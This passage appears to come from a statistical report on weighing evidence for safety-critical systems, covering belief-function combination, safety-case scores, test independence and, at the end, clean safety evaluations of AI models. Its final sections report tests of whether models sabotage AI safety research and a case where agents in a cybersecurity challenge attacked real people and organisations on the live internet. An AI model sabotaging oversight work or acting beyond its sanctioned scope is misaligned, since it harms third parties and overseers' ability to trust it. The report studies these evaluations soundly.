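Switching to Bayes' theorem doesn't avoid the problem. When every source puts all its mass on single answers, Dempster's rule multiplies the masses for each answer and rescales the results to sum to 1. A Bayesian who started with equal probabilities for the three diseases and treated the doctors' numbers as independent likelihoods would get the same 100% and 0.5%. The example therefore gives no reason to prefer one framework to the other. Verbert, Babuška and De Schutter (2017), in *Bayesian and Dempster-Shafer reasoning for knowledge-based fault diagnosis*, compared the two on a practical engineering task and concluded that the better choice depends on the problem and the user's needs.

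According to *Zadeh Example*, a tutorial for a statistical software package, Rolf Haenni's 2005 reply to Zadeh showed that the strange result came more from Zadeh's model of the situation than from the rule. This seems right. If both doctors are completely reliable and each has ruled out a different disease, the patient must have a tumour. Anyone who finds that absurd doubts that both doctors are completely reliable, and should include that doubt in the masses.

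The tutorial includes it by assuming only that at least one of the doctors is right. This assigns a belief of 0.98 to "meningitis or concussion" and reduces the plausibility of a tumour to 2%. But when sources agree, this weaker assumption can make their combined belief lower than either source's own. The two reviewers who each gave 0.9 to "acceptable" would have a combined belief of 0.81.

A veto is harder to notice when the result looks reasonable. *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination*, by Albena Tchamova and Jean Dezert, criticizes the rule's "dictatorial power". Suppose a program's designers assign a mass of 0.9 to "no fault" and 0.1 to "no fault, or only a harmless one". An inspector assigns 0.7 to "a dangerous fault" and 0.1 to "no fault, or only a harmless one", and leaves 0.2 uncommitted. Dempster's rule returns the designers' masses unchanged. The inspector's warning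 appears only in the conflict, 0.7, which the rule discards.

An assessor should therefore always look at k before rescaling. When the conflict is serious, Aguirre and his co-authors recommend rechecking the information or collecting more.

### Discounting and rival rules

Shafer's remedy was to discount each source before combining them. An assessor who thinks a source is reliable with probability r multiplies all its masses by r and leaves the other 1 − r uncommitted. With r = 0.9, the masses from Zadeh's first doctor become 0.891 on meningitis, 0.009 on a tumour and 0.1 uncommitted. Combining the two doctors' discounted masses gives meningitis and concussion a belief of 47% each and a tumour 1%, with 5% uncommitted. Discounting the designers in the same way raises the belief in a dangerous fault from 0 to 19%.

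The assessor needs a value for r, but a company may have no record of how often its reviewers or its designers' arguments were wrong. *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources* (Haenni and Hartmann, 2005) presents a general model of such sources, which includes several earlier results as special cases.

Ronald Yager's version of the rule moves all the conflict to the whole set of answers instead of rescaling, as if the sources had provided no information about that part. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade's version assigns each conflicting product to "one or the other". If one doctor diagnoses meningitis and the other diagnoses concussion, the product goes to "meningitis or concussion".

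| Treatment of Zadeh's example | Belief in a tumour | Plausibility of a tumour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dempster's rule | 100% | 100% |
| Dempster's rule, each doctor 90% reliable | 1.0% | 6.3% |
| Yager's rule | 0.01% | 100% |
| Dubois and Prade's rule | 0.01% | 2.0% |

Yager's rule discards a lot of information, since both doctors had thought a tumour improbable and the result makes it fully plausible. Dubois and Prade's rule keeps more of it. But with either rule, the answer depends on the order in which the assessor combines the evidence. Suppose two tools report that a program is safe and a third reports that it is unsafe, each with a mass of 0.9 on its conclusion and 0.1 uncommitted. If the assessor combines the two favourable reports first, the belief that the program is safe is 10%. If the unfavourable report comes second, it is 83%. Dempster's rule gives 91% in any order. Combining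 all three reports at once avoids the problem, but the assessor then has to start again whenever new evidence arrives.

Smets kept the conflict as mass on no answer, so that readers can see how badly the sources disagreed. Pichon and Denœux (2010) add a new formal justification for this version in *The Unnormalized Dempster's Rule of Combination*. There are many other combination rules. In *The SDL Combination Rule of Evidence*, Smarandache and Dezert (2004) proposed one that rescales each set of answers separately, and compared it with several others.

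Having several combination rules is a problem because an assessor can try them and pick the one that gives the most convenient answer. Discounting is easier to defend because it requires the assessor to state how much they trust each source, which they can do before seeing the combined result.

### Belief functions in a fault tree

Analysts usually bring component data into a safety case through a fault tree. They have used belief functions in fault trees since Dempster and Augustine Kong's early work, mainly because component data are often too sparse to give a single failure probability.

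Aguirre and his colleagues analyze a system with two components, here called the pump and the valve. The pump has a mass of 0.3 on "fails", 0.65 on "works" and 0.05 uncommitted, so its chance of failure is between 0.3 and 0.35. The valve has 0.05 on "fails", 0.85 on "works" and 0.1 uncommitted, so its chance of failure is between 0.05 and 0.15.

If either component can do the job alone, the system fails only when both fail. If the failures are independent, the probability of that is between 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 and 0.35 × 0.15 = 0.0525. If the assessor can't assume independence, the upper limit rises to 0.15, because the pump and the valve can't fail together more often than the valve fails. The lower limit drops to 0, because they might never fail on the same occasion.

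| The system fails if | Chance of failure, independent components | Chance of failure, nothing assumed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| both components fail | 0.015 to 0.0525 | 0 to 0.15 |
| either component fails | 0.335 to 0.4475 | 0.30 to 0.50 |

Independence cuts the upper limit by almost two-thirds for the system with a backup, but by only about a tenth for the system without one.

The assessor may know something about how failures are related. Suppose tests show that a valve failure sometimes makes the pump fail too. Aguirre and colleagues express this as another belief function and combine it with the component data using Dempster's rule. In the extreme case, a valve failure always makes the pump fail. The system then fails whenever the valve does, so its chance of failure must be between 0.05 and 0.15. Ordinary interval arithmetic gives this range, but the belief-function formula gives 0.018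 to 0.054.

The formula goes wrong because the pump's own data, which mostly support the conclusion that it works, conflict with the claim that a valve failure breaks the pump. The rule discards the cases in which the valve fails and the pump works, which makes valve failures look rarer than the data showed. Aguirre and his co-authors consider it an advantage that their method uses the pump's data, which the interval calculation ignores, but in this case those data make the system look about three times safer than it is.

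### Scores for whole safety cases

Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to calculate confidence in an entire safety case. Graydon and Holloway reviewed twelve such techniques in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), a NASA report with a 2017 journal version. Six use Dempster-Shafer theory or a close relative, five use Bayesian networks (diagrams of how probabilities depend on each other), and one uses weighted averages. Typically, an analyst rates each item of evidence, and formulas combine the ratings step by step into a measure of confidence in the claim that the system is safe.

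Jérémie Guiochet and two colleagues built a version in which an analyst can be uncertain about a claim but can't disbelieve it. Lian Duan and colleagues used Audun Jøsang's subjective logic, in which every opinion divides a total of 1 among belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and corresponds to a beta distribution. In the usual version, n clean trials give an uncertainty of 2/(n + 2), or 0.00067 for 3,000 trials. Walley's model with s = 2 gives the same value as the upper limit on the chance of failure.

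There was little evidence that any of these scores were accurate. Łukasz Cyra and Janusz Górski asked 31 master's students to rate arguments on a five-point scale. When the students rated the same argument twice, their answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 points, and the technique's ratings differed from the students' by 0.7 to 1.1 points. This is encouraging, but the researchers had tuned the technique on the same answers. In a survey about another method, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, and the other 8 were neutral. All 21 had seen a presentation about the method but no data on how well it worked.

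Graydon and Holloway then reproduced the published examples and altered them. They turned one, from a Dempster-Shafer method by Anaheed Ayoub and colleagues, into an argument about 21 hazards, with good evidence for nearly all of them and a score of 0.801. When they changed the evidence on one hazard from 80% favourable to 90% unfavourable, the score fell only to 0.765, still high enough to be accepted under the method. They then merged 19 of the well-supported hazards into one, without changing the system, and the score fell to 0.079.

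A method based on Bayesian networks failed differently. Cutting confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered confidence that the system was safe only from 90% to 86%. Someone who thought the hazard analysis was almost certainly incomplete would not be 86% sure that the system was safe.

They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve techniques. Guiochet's wasn't among the nine, but only because the paper had no worked example they could reproduce. They concluded that nobody should use these techniques to decide whether to put a critical system into service unless there is strong, direct evidence that the scores can be trusted. They didn't claim that Dempster-Shafer theory or probability theory is wrong.

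### Replies to the counterexamples

Later researchers tried to remove the faults. Wang and others improved one of the Dempster-Shafer methods by allowing at most two premises at each step. In *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021) doubt that real safety cases can keep to this limit. Their own method calculates only a lower bound on belief in each claim, so it does not need an estimate of how probable a conclusion is when one of its premises is false. They report that it behaves as expected on the altered examples.

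*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives the fullest reply. Assurance 2.0 is their procedure for writing and checking safety cases. Assessors first look for objections, then judge whether the argument is logically sound, and calculate probabilities only for arguments that pass. They would not calculate one for an argument with 90% unfavourable evidence on one hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby think Dempster-Shafer methods do badly because they use a single calculation for all three judgements.

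This answers the examples in which one item is obviously bad, but it helps less when an item is merely doubtful. One of Bloomfield and Rushby's formulas averages the confidence in each subclaim, so two subclaims at 95% and 50% give 72.5%. Splitting the stronger subclaim into ten, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived, because the smaller subclaims would each have less evidence and so deserve less confidence. That is often true of tests, but less clearly true of hazards, where an engineer may be able to divide one hazard into ten and prove each of them absent as firmly as before. The average is meant to measure how much of the concern about a claim the evidence has removed, not the probability that all the subclaims are true, which can't be above 50% in either version.

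Graydon and Holloway also complained that few of the techniques include guidance on what to do with a score. In answer, Bloomfield and Rushby put the score into the formula that Ord and colleagues used for particle colliders, as the probability that the argument is sound. A score of 95% then leaves a 5% chance that the argument is wrong. If the system would fail on one trial in 100 in that case, the overall chance of failure is at least 0.0005.

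### Safety cases for frontier AI models

Developers of the most capable AI models have begun to consider safety cases too. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied an earlier version of Assurance 2.0 to the argument that a model can't do serious harm through cyberattacks. They used ordinary probabilities rather than belief functions, which they considered more complicated than simple cases need.

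They studied a small part of that argument, the claim that the developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. This claim relies on three subclaims: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five more, and the model is offline a day later. They assigned these illustrative probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8. They also allowed for doubts about four supporting assumptions, making seven components in all.

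Multiplying the seven probabilities gave a confidence of 0.2. Subtracting the sum of the seven doubts from 1, which is valid even if the components are related, gave a negative number, which they rounded up to 0. To reach 95% confidence by either method, each component would need about 99.3%. They thought this would be extremely hard to achieve, and the seven components were only a fragment of an argument. With 70 independent components, each would need 99.93%.

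Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either method for general use, because both always give very low confidence for a large argument. Some of that pessimism is justified, because if the seven-day claim needs all three subclaims, its probability can't exceed that of the weakest, 0.6, however the three are related. Barrett and colleagues note that the subclaims aren't strictly separate, since a quick revision of the safety case leaves more time to take the model offline. A developer could use this to argue for a higher figure, but would have to model the timing of the whole response instead of combining three separate scores.

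Barrett and colleagues suggest getting the probabilities from language models instead of a panel of experts, so that outsiders can reproduce the estimates. Reproducibility is useful, but Graydon and Holloway point out that a technique that always reported medium confidence would also be reproducible. They would also want to know whether systems with higher scores later have fewer accidents. This is hard to check because accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety arguments confidential.

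## Check that the tests count as independent, representative trials

Most of the bounds so far use the formula (1 − p)^n for the chance of a clean record. This formula is correct only if the trials are independent, their mix of inputs matches real use, somebody notices every failure and the system doesn't change. Violating any of these conditions can weaken the bound from 3,000 clean trials far more than switching from one reasonable prior to another.

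### When one failure makes the next more likely

Failures often occur in runs. A control program's inputs usually change gradually, so once they reach values that trigger a fault, they may stay there for many trials. A failure can also corrupt the program's memory, making another failure more likely.

The Klotz model, which dates from 1973, describes this with one extra number. Let λ be the chance that the trial after a failure also fails. If the overall failure probability is p on every trial, the chance of a failure after a pass has to be (1 − λ)p/(1 − p). The chance of n passes in a row is then

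(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p)]^(n−1).

When λ = p, the trials are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − p)^n. When λ = 1, every trial repeats the result of the first, so the chance of seeing no failures is 1 − p however many trials there are.

| λ | Average length of a run of failures | Chance of 3,000 passes if p = 0.001 | 95% bound on p after 3,000 passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal to p (independent) | 1 | 5.0% | 0.0010 |
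| 0.5 | 2 | 22% | 0.0020 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 74% | 0.0099 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 97% | 0.088 |
| 1 | unlimited | 99.9% | 0.95 |

If failures come in runs of ten, a system has about a tenth as many runs as it would have single failures at the same failure rate, so a test series can easily miss them all. The 3,000 trials in the bottom row provide only as much evidence as one independent trial.

Dependence in the other direction, where a failure makes the next trial more likely to pass, hardly matters. Even if two failures never occur in a row, a system with p = 0.001 passes all 3,000 trials 4.96% of the time instead of 4.97%.

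### Adding doubt about independence to the worst case

Assessors rarely know λ. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor state a probability that the trials are positively dependent, then use conservative Bayesian inference to find the worst case. In their example, a nuclear protection system has to meet a limit of 10^-4. They used three beta priors, each with a mean of 10^-4 and a 5% probability of positive dependence. With each prior, as the system passed more tests, the worst-case confidence that it met the limit rose and then fell towards zero.

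The same thing happens in the running example, where the assessor is 80% sure that p is at most 0.0001 and wants to claim that it is at most 0.001. If there is also a 1% probability that the trials are positively dependent, the worst prior puts that 1% on a system with p just above 0.001 and λ = 1. Such a system has a 99.9% chance of passing every trial, however many are run.

| Clean trials | No doubt about independence | 1% doubt | 1% doubt, if the 80% is on perfection |
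| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3,000 | 98.4% | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 96.7% | 98.8% |
| 30,000 | over 99.99% | 80% | 98.8% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 0.4% | 98.8% |

The worst prior puts the whole 80% at p = 0.0001, and a system that fails that often has a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing 100,000 independent trials. A system whose trials are dependent explains that many passes much better. If the assessor can put the 80% on perfection instead, the confidence doesn't fall, because a perfect system is certain to pass every trial.

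Salako and Zhao's second paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), gives the limit that confidence approaches in that case. If θ is the prior probability of perfection, φ the probability of positive dependence and b the claimed bound, the limit is

θ/(θ + (1 − b)φ).

In their example, an assessor is 70% sure that a reactor protection system has no faults, and the claimed bound is 10^-4. With 5% doubt about independence, the formula limits the confidence that testing can give to 93.3%. Testing can give 95% confidence only if the doubt is below 3.7%.

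Small doubts can greatly raise the bound. Salako and Zhao considered 100,000 clean tests of a system that can't be assumed perfect. The 99% bound was 4.7 × 10^-5 when they assumed the tests were independent, but 0.1, over 2,000 times higher, when they allowed a 0.35% probability of positive dependence. In the running example, the worst-case 95% bound after 3,000 trials is 0.0006 with no doubt, 0.0016 with 3% doubt and 0.38 with 5% doubt.

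The jump occurs when the dependent explanation alone has more than 5% of the posterior probability. Loosening the claim from 0.001 to 0.01 barely reduces that share, because a system with λ = 1 has a 99% chance of a clean record even at p = 0.01. The assessor has to keep loosening the claim until p is high enough that the system would have had a substantial chance of failing its first trial (38% in the example with 5% doubt).

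These results depend on allowing λ to be 1, which is an extreme form of dependence. Resetting the system after each trial and drawing the inputs at random are good grounds for ruling this out, and an assessor who can argue that λ is at most 0.9 loses only a factor of ten. A failure followed by a long run of passes also rules out λ = 1, so confidence can eventually rise towards certainty, although this may take an enormous number of passes.

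The Klotz model keeps λ fixed and lets each result depend only on the previous one, so it can't represent a system that fails more often every winter. Salako and Zhao suggest repeating the analysis with a more general model if an assessor doubts this one.

### The operational profile

A system's operational profile is the mix of conditions it meets in use. If the tests have a different mix, they estimate the failure probability for that mix instead of for actual use.

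*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) shows how much a mismatch between the expected and actual mix of demands can matter. In its example, 3,000 failure-free tests are divided among five classes of demand. The rarest class is expected to make up 0.2% of demands, so it gets six tests. If the expected profile is right, the 95% confidence bound on the probability of failure per demand is about 0.001. If the rarest class actually makes up 10.2% of demands, the bound is 0.040.

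Six passes are weak evidence about that class, since they are compatible at the 95% level with a failure probability of 39%. A 39% failure rate adds only 0.0008 to p when the class makes up 0.2% of demands, but 0.040 when it makes up 10.2%.

For a quick, cautious estimate, the assessor can divide each class's share in use by its share in the tests and multiply the original bound by the largest ratio. Here the largest ratio is 10.2/0.2 = 51, which gives a bound of 0.051, as if only 59 of the 3,000 tests counted.

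Running extra tests on the rare classes is an easy remedy. The next table shows the worst-case bound if any one class is ten percentage points more common than expected.

| Tests, all passed | Worst 95% bound on p |
| --- | --- |
| The original 3,000 | 0.040 |
| 300 more on the rarest class | 0.0022 |
| 300 more on each of the five classes | 0.0010 |

When the uncertainty is smaller, the remedy requires fewer extra tests. With 50 very rare classes, giving each at least five tests adds at most 250 to the 4,600 needed for 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.001. For comparison, the main protection software at Sizewell B went through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of 0.001.

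The remedy works only for classes of demand that somebody has thought of. The system could fail on every demand in an untested class, so if that class makes up 1% of demands, p could be 0.01 however many other tests pass. AECL's engineers missed such a class, fast typing, when they tested the Therac-25.

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives another example. Some critical software has a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on. The developer's operating history excludes that combination because it seems irrelevant to normal use. A new customer whose equipment occasionally produces the combination will see failures that do not appear in the history, even though the customer's inputs differ from the recorded ones in only one respect.

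### How much detail the record keeps

An assessor can compare profiles only if somebody recorded the conditions of each trial. The type of each failure matters too, as Salako and Muhammad (2026) show in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. They studied a self-driving car's monitor, which either allows the car's planned movement or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger.

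The comparison is between two kinds of log, one that records only the number of failures and one that also records the type of each. The assessor starts 90% sure that the monitor fails on at most about one decision in 10^10, and wants to be 95% sure of a looser bound. The assessor also states a lowest possible failure rate, either for all failures together or for each type separately.

The two logs lead to exactly the same worst-case result when there are no failures, but to very different results after one failure. Suppose the failure comes after about 9 × 10^11 correct decisions and the log gives its type. If the assessor has stated a lowest rate of 10^-15 for each type, the monitor needs about 10^13 more correct decisions to restore 95% confidence, about a thousand times as many as an assessor would calculate from the log without types. If the assessor has stated only a lowest rate for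 all failures together, no number of correct decisions restores that confidence.

This last result also comes from a prior of zero. Under the worst prior, a good monitor never intervenes needlessly, and all its rare failures are missed dangers. A single needless intervention then proves that the monitor isn't good. An assessor who knows only that "a failure" occurred can't draw that conclusion, so the less detailed log gives the more optimistic answer, even though both calculations are worst cases. Salako and Muhammad show that the cautious way to use such a log is to repeat the calculation for every possible combination of failure types and report the lowest confidence.

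Their exact figures shouldn't carry much weight. The 10^13 depends on the lowest rate of 10^-15, which is very hard to justify, and they chose the reliability targets as illustrations unconnected to crash rates. They also assume that every decision in the log is labelled correctly. To label a case where the monitor brakes and nothing happens, someone has to work out, usually by simulation, whether there would have been a crash without the braking.

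### Failures that nobody notices

Suppose a test check notices each failure with probability d. A trial then shows a failure with probability pd, so a clean record bounds pd instead of p, and the rule of three becomes

p is at most about 3/(nd).

If the check catches half of all failures, the bound after 3,000 trials doubles to 0.002, and if it catches one in a hundred, the bound is 0.1. If it catches fewer than one in a thousand, the clean record doesn't rule out that the system always fails.

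Missed failures weaken a Bayesian update in the same way. An assessor who began at even odds between p = 0.0001 and p = 0.001 gave the higher value a 6% probability after 3,000 passes. That probability becomes 21% if d = 0.5. If d = 0.01, it is 49%, so the assessor has learned almost nothing from the tests.

When d is unknown, the assessor has to average over its possible values. Suppose the same assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that the check catches every failure and a 10% chance that it is broken and catches none.

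| Clean trials | Probability that p = 0.001 | Probability that the check is broken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 16% | 22% |
| 30,000 | 41% | 82% |

The assessor is more worried about the system after 30,000 passes than after 3,000. Even the better system would probably have failed within 30,000 tests, so the long clean run is mainly evidence that the check doesn't work. A broken check has the same effect on the calculation as λ = 1, and Salako and Zhao give undetected failures as one reason to doubt independence. A single prior at least gives a usable answer in this case, whereas a near-ignorant set of priors gave an interval from 0 to 1.

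The assessor can measure d by planting known failures and counting how many the check catches. The planted failures have to be as hard to notice as real ones. If the check catches 50 out of 50, the 95% lower bound on d is 0.94, which raises the upper bound on p only from 0.0010 to 0.0011. Each of the two bounds can be wrong 5% of the time, so the combined confidence is at least 90%.

Detection is harder for some systems than for others. Bishop and Povyakalo point out that it is fairly easy for a reactor protection system, because every simulated incident should shut the reactor down.

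### Changes after the tests

A clean test record is direct evidence only about the version tested. Suppose the developers patch the system after its 3,000 passes, and the assessor is 90% sure that the new version is no worse than the old one. The worst-case confidence that the old version's p was at most 0.001 was 98.4%. If the quality of the patch is independent of the quality of the old version, the confidence that the new version's p is at most 0.001 is at least 0.9 × 98.4%, or 88.6%.

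If the two might be related, the worst case is 82.5%. As with the updated self-driving car, the worst prior assigns the doubt to the case where the old version was perfect and the patch made it worse. The old tests raise the probability of that case from 10% to 16%. More tests of the old version would raise it further, and only tests of the new version or a better argument about the patch can reduce it.

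*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies a "no worse than" belief to a self-driving car that moves to a new operating environment. The earlier driving raises confidence meaningfully, but the gain levels off as more of that driving accumulates. The paper leaves software updates to future work. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) argues that only expert judgement can assess the effect of a change, and that uncertainty about this effect often outweighs what the old data provide.

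Some systems change without their users knowing. For a service built on a large language model, *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) includes the model's weights, standing instructions, filters and request-routing software in the tested configuration. It recommends stating which version and conditions of use a reliability claim covers, and which changes require a new assessment.

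### Ladkin and Littlewood's prerequisites

Ladkin and Littlewood wrote their conditions for engineers who use IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic control systems. Its guidance on statistical evaluation uses two models. A Bernoulli process is a series of independent trials with a constant failure probability, and a Poisson process is the equivalent for software that runs continuously. Assessors had told Ladkin that many developers simply put their operating hours into the formulas. Before anyone does so, the two authors require evidence that:

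- the software's operation really is a Bernoulli or Poisson process;
- the program always gives the same output for the same input, with no influence from earlier trials;
- the probability of failure stays constant;
- the future inputs have the same distribution as the recorded ones, and "same" means identical;
- somebody detected and recorded every failure, including any that another failure hid;
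- the software starts each trial from a defined initial state, or the assessor can recognise and leave out every trial where it didn't;
- no unnoticed feature of the environment affected the results.

The last condition is easy to miss. The developer of one moderately critical program assured its assessors that it didn't depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

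The second condition can hold even for a program that has memory. For example, a program that shuts down a process when the temperature rises too fast has to remember earlier readings, but the assessor can treat the whole sequence of readings as a single input, as long as the program clears its memory before the next sequence.

Treating use as a series of independent, representative trials works much less well for an operating system with 10^8 hours of failure-free use. The only plausible trial is a whole run from start-up to shutdown, with every input in order, and the same sequence will hardly ever occur twice. Ladkin and Littlewood could not see how anyone would show that future runs will have the same distribution. Linux also breaks the condition on initial states, because it deliberately leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up to help generate random numbers.

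The plain formulas require these strict conditions. An assessor who can't meet one of them can sometimes calculate how much this weakens the result, as Bishop and Povyakalo do for a changed profile, but must be able to limit how far the condition is violated. Ladkin and Littlewood reason that software inherits a reliability requirement from the safety function it carries out. They knew of very few cases in which anyone had adequately demonstrated to assessors that the software met this requirement.

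## Judge a clean safety evaluation of an AI model

Large language models do not meet several of Ladkin and Littlewood's conditions in ordinary use. A model can give different answers to the same prompt, and users send it inputs that its developer never listed. Evaluators still run a model many times, count the harmful outcomes and sometimes find none.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published such a result in April 2026. It tested whether four of Anthropic's Claude models, two of them before release, would sabotage safety research. The models worked on tasks such as adjusting the behaviour of a hypothetical future model, and had opportunities to undermine the work without being prompted to. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues report no unprompted sabotage by any of the four. In an earlier study by the institute,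 *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four frontier models as coding assistants and also found no confirmed sabotage.

The more independent runs a model completes without sabotage, the tighter the upper bound on its sabotage rate. By the rule of three, 300 such runs of one model put the 95% upper bound for those tasks at about 1%. If the assessor pools equal numbers of runs from four models, the bound applies only to their average rate, so one model's rate could be up to four times the bound.

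The zero also covers only one kind of behaviour, unprompted sabotage, in one kind of situation. It doesn't measure how a model acts when it takes over a task that earlier steps have already begun to sabotage, which Kirk and colleagues tested separately, or how models act in other work. In July 2026 UK AISI discovered that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by using tools) had attacked real targets during a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of the institute's 122 runs across several models, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations.

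### What 520 harmless answers are worth

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security company's research group, calculates how far a clean result should change an assessor's mind. The main example uses AdvBench, a public set of 520 prompts that try to get harmful answers out of a model. Suppose the model's harm rate is either 0.001 or half that, 0.0005, and all 520 answers are harmless. The likelihood ratio for the higher rate against the lower one is

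[(1 − 0.001)/(1 − 0.0005)]^520 = 0.77.

Each harmless answer multiplies the odds on the higher rate by about 0.9995, so 520 of them multiply the odds by 0.77. The next table shows the results for three priors after 520 harmless answers, after 3,000 harmless answers, and after 520 answers of which one was harmful.

| Prior probability that the rate is 0.001 | After 520 harmless answers | After 3,000 harmless answers | After one harmful answer in 520 |
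| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 7.9% | 2.4% | 14.6% |
| 50% | 43.5% | 18.2% | 60.7% |
| 90% | 87.4% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

Finding no harmful answers in 520 prompts barely changes any of the three opinions, and a single harmful answer would change them more. The same result is strong evidence about more common harms. If the rate is either 0.01 or 0.005, the clean result divides the odds on the higher rate by almost 14. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless.

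For small rates, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is about −np(1 − r), where p is the higher rate and r is the lower rate divided by the higher one. Halving the odds requires np(1 − r) to reach 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. If nobody can afford more than 100,000 prompts and r is 0.5, this is possible only when p is at least

0.69/(100,000 × 0.5) ≈ 1.4 × 10^-5.

Below that rate, even 100,000 harmless answers wouldn't halve the odds. For the same number of prompts to make the odds ten times smaller, p would have to be at least 4.6 × 10^-5. Kaur suggests that evaluators who suspect a catastrophic harm is rarer than this should look for other kinds of evidence instead of a larger benchmark.

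The limit applies only to telling a small rate from half that rate. The 100,000 harmless answers would still put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at 3 in 100,000, and they would almost rule out a rate of one in a thousand. Whether that is enough depends on how often people will use the model and how bad the harm would be.

Better attackers can get below the limit without more prompts. Suppose a team of experts would extract a harmful answer from 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. An ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to match that at a rate of 0.001. But if the team would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, five failed campaigns together would be weaker evidence than the single failure in the first case. A high success rate therefore indicates a good test only if the attackers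 fail much more often against acceptable models.

These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, and real ones are hard to get. To measure the 90%, evaluators need a reference model they know has the dangerous capability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their procedures succeed against them. The 10% is even harder to measure, because evaluators need a model they know is acceptable.

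### Prompts that aren't independent

The likelihood ratio of 0.77 holds only if the 520 prompts are approximately independent. Benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template, so a model that refuses one is likely to refuse the rest. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 520 prompts count as 153 and the likelihood ratio rises to 0.93. Kaur considers this correction rough and recommends modelling the dependence directly.

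Anthropic's report on its older model Claude 2 shows how easy it is to lose track of what is being counted. Of 328 prompts, 4 produced an answer that evaluators judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the report counts harmful cases by prompt. A reader can calculate a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that cause trouble, but can't work out the share of answers, which is what users would experience. Similarly, if an expert sends a hundred probes, each based on the reply to the last, they make up one trial because they aren't independent. A second independent trial would require a fresh start.

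The prompts also have to resemble real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The gap isn't surprising, since the benchmark prompts are meant to imitate attackers, and the comparison didn't include real attacks. Because of this gap, a clean benchmark result can't by itself bound the rate of harm in everyday conversations.

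### Concluding that a capability is absent

A policy often needs a yes-or-no answer about whether a model can do something dangerous. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose a statistical test in which the evaluator sets a threshold success rate, assumes that the model reaches it, and rejects that assumption only if the model succeeds too few times in n trials. "Absent" therefore means that the success rate is below the threshold. They applied the test to published data and found that several widely cited negative findings came from too few trials to support the thresholds that the accompanying policies implied.

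With a threshold of 0.001 and a 5% error rate, a test that allows no successes needs 2,995 trials. But it often rejects models that meet the threshold. A model with a rate of 0.0005 has only a 22% chance of passing. To pass such models reliably, an evaluator has to run a longer test that allows a few successes.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi shorten the test by checking the likelihood ratio during the trials and stopping once it is decisive in either direction. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average. But a short clean record still isn't enough. A model exactly at the threshold has a 0.999^n chance of producing no successes in n trials, so a rule that clears models after fewer than 2,995 clean trials will wrongly clear such a model more than 5% of the time.

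They also correct for testing many capabilities at once. If an evaluator tests ten capabilities and wants at most a 5% chance of wrongly declaring any of them absent, the simplest correction is to limit each test to a 0.5% chance of error. Each capability then needs 5,296 clean trials instead of 2,995.

### When a dangerous task has several steps

Some dangerous tasks, such as setting up an agent's own infrastructure, are too long for evaluators to expect a complete success in any practical number of runs. Evaluators can divide the task into milestones, start the agent from a prepared state before each one, and record whether it passes. In 2024 Phuong and colleagues tested two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models this way. On a task with four milestones, both models failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone.

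Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, use those forty failures to calculate how many attempts an agent can make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%. An attempt is one try at one milestone. The number depends on what happens after an attempt fails.

If the agent has the same chance p of passing each milestone, forty failures in a row have probability (1 − p)^40. This falls to 2.5% at p = 0.088, so at 97.5% confidence p is at most 0.088.

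- Suppose every failure sends the agent back to the beginning. It then needs four successes in a row. Within B attempts, such a run can end at B − 3 different points, and each has a probability of at most 0.088^4, or about 6 in 100,000. The total stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts.
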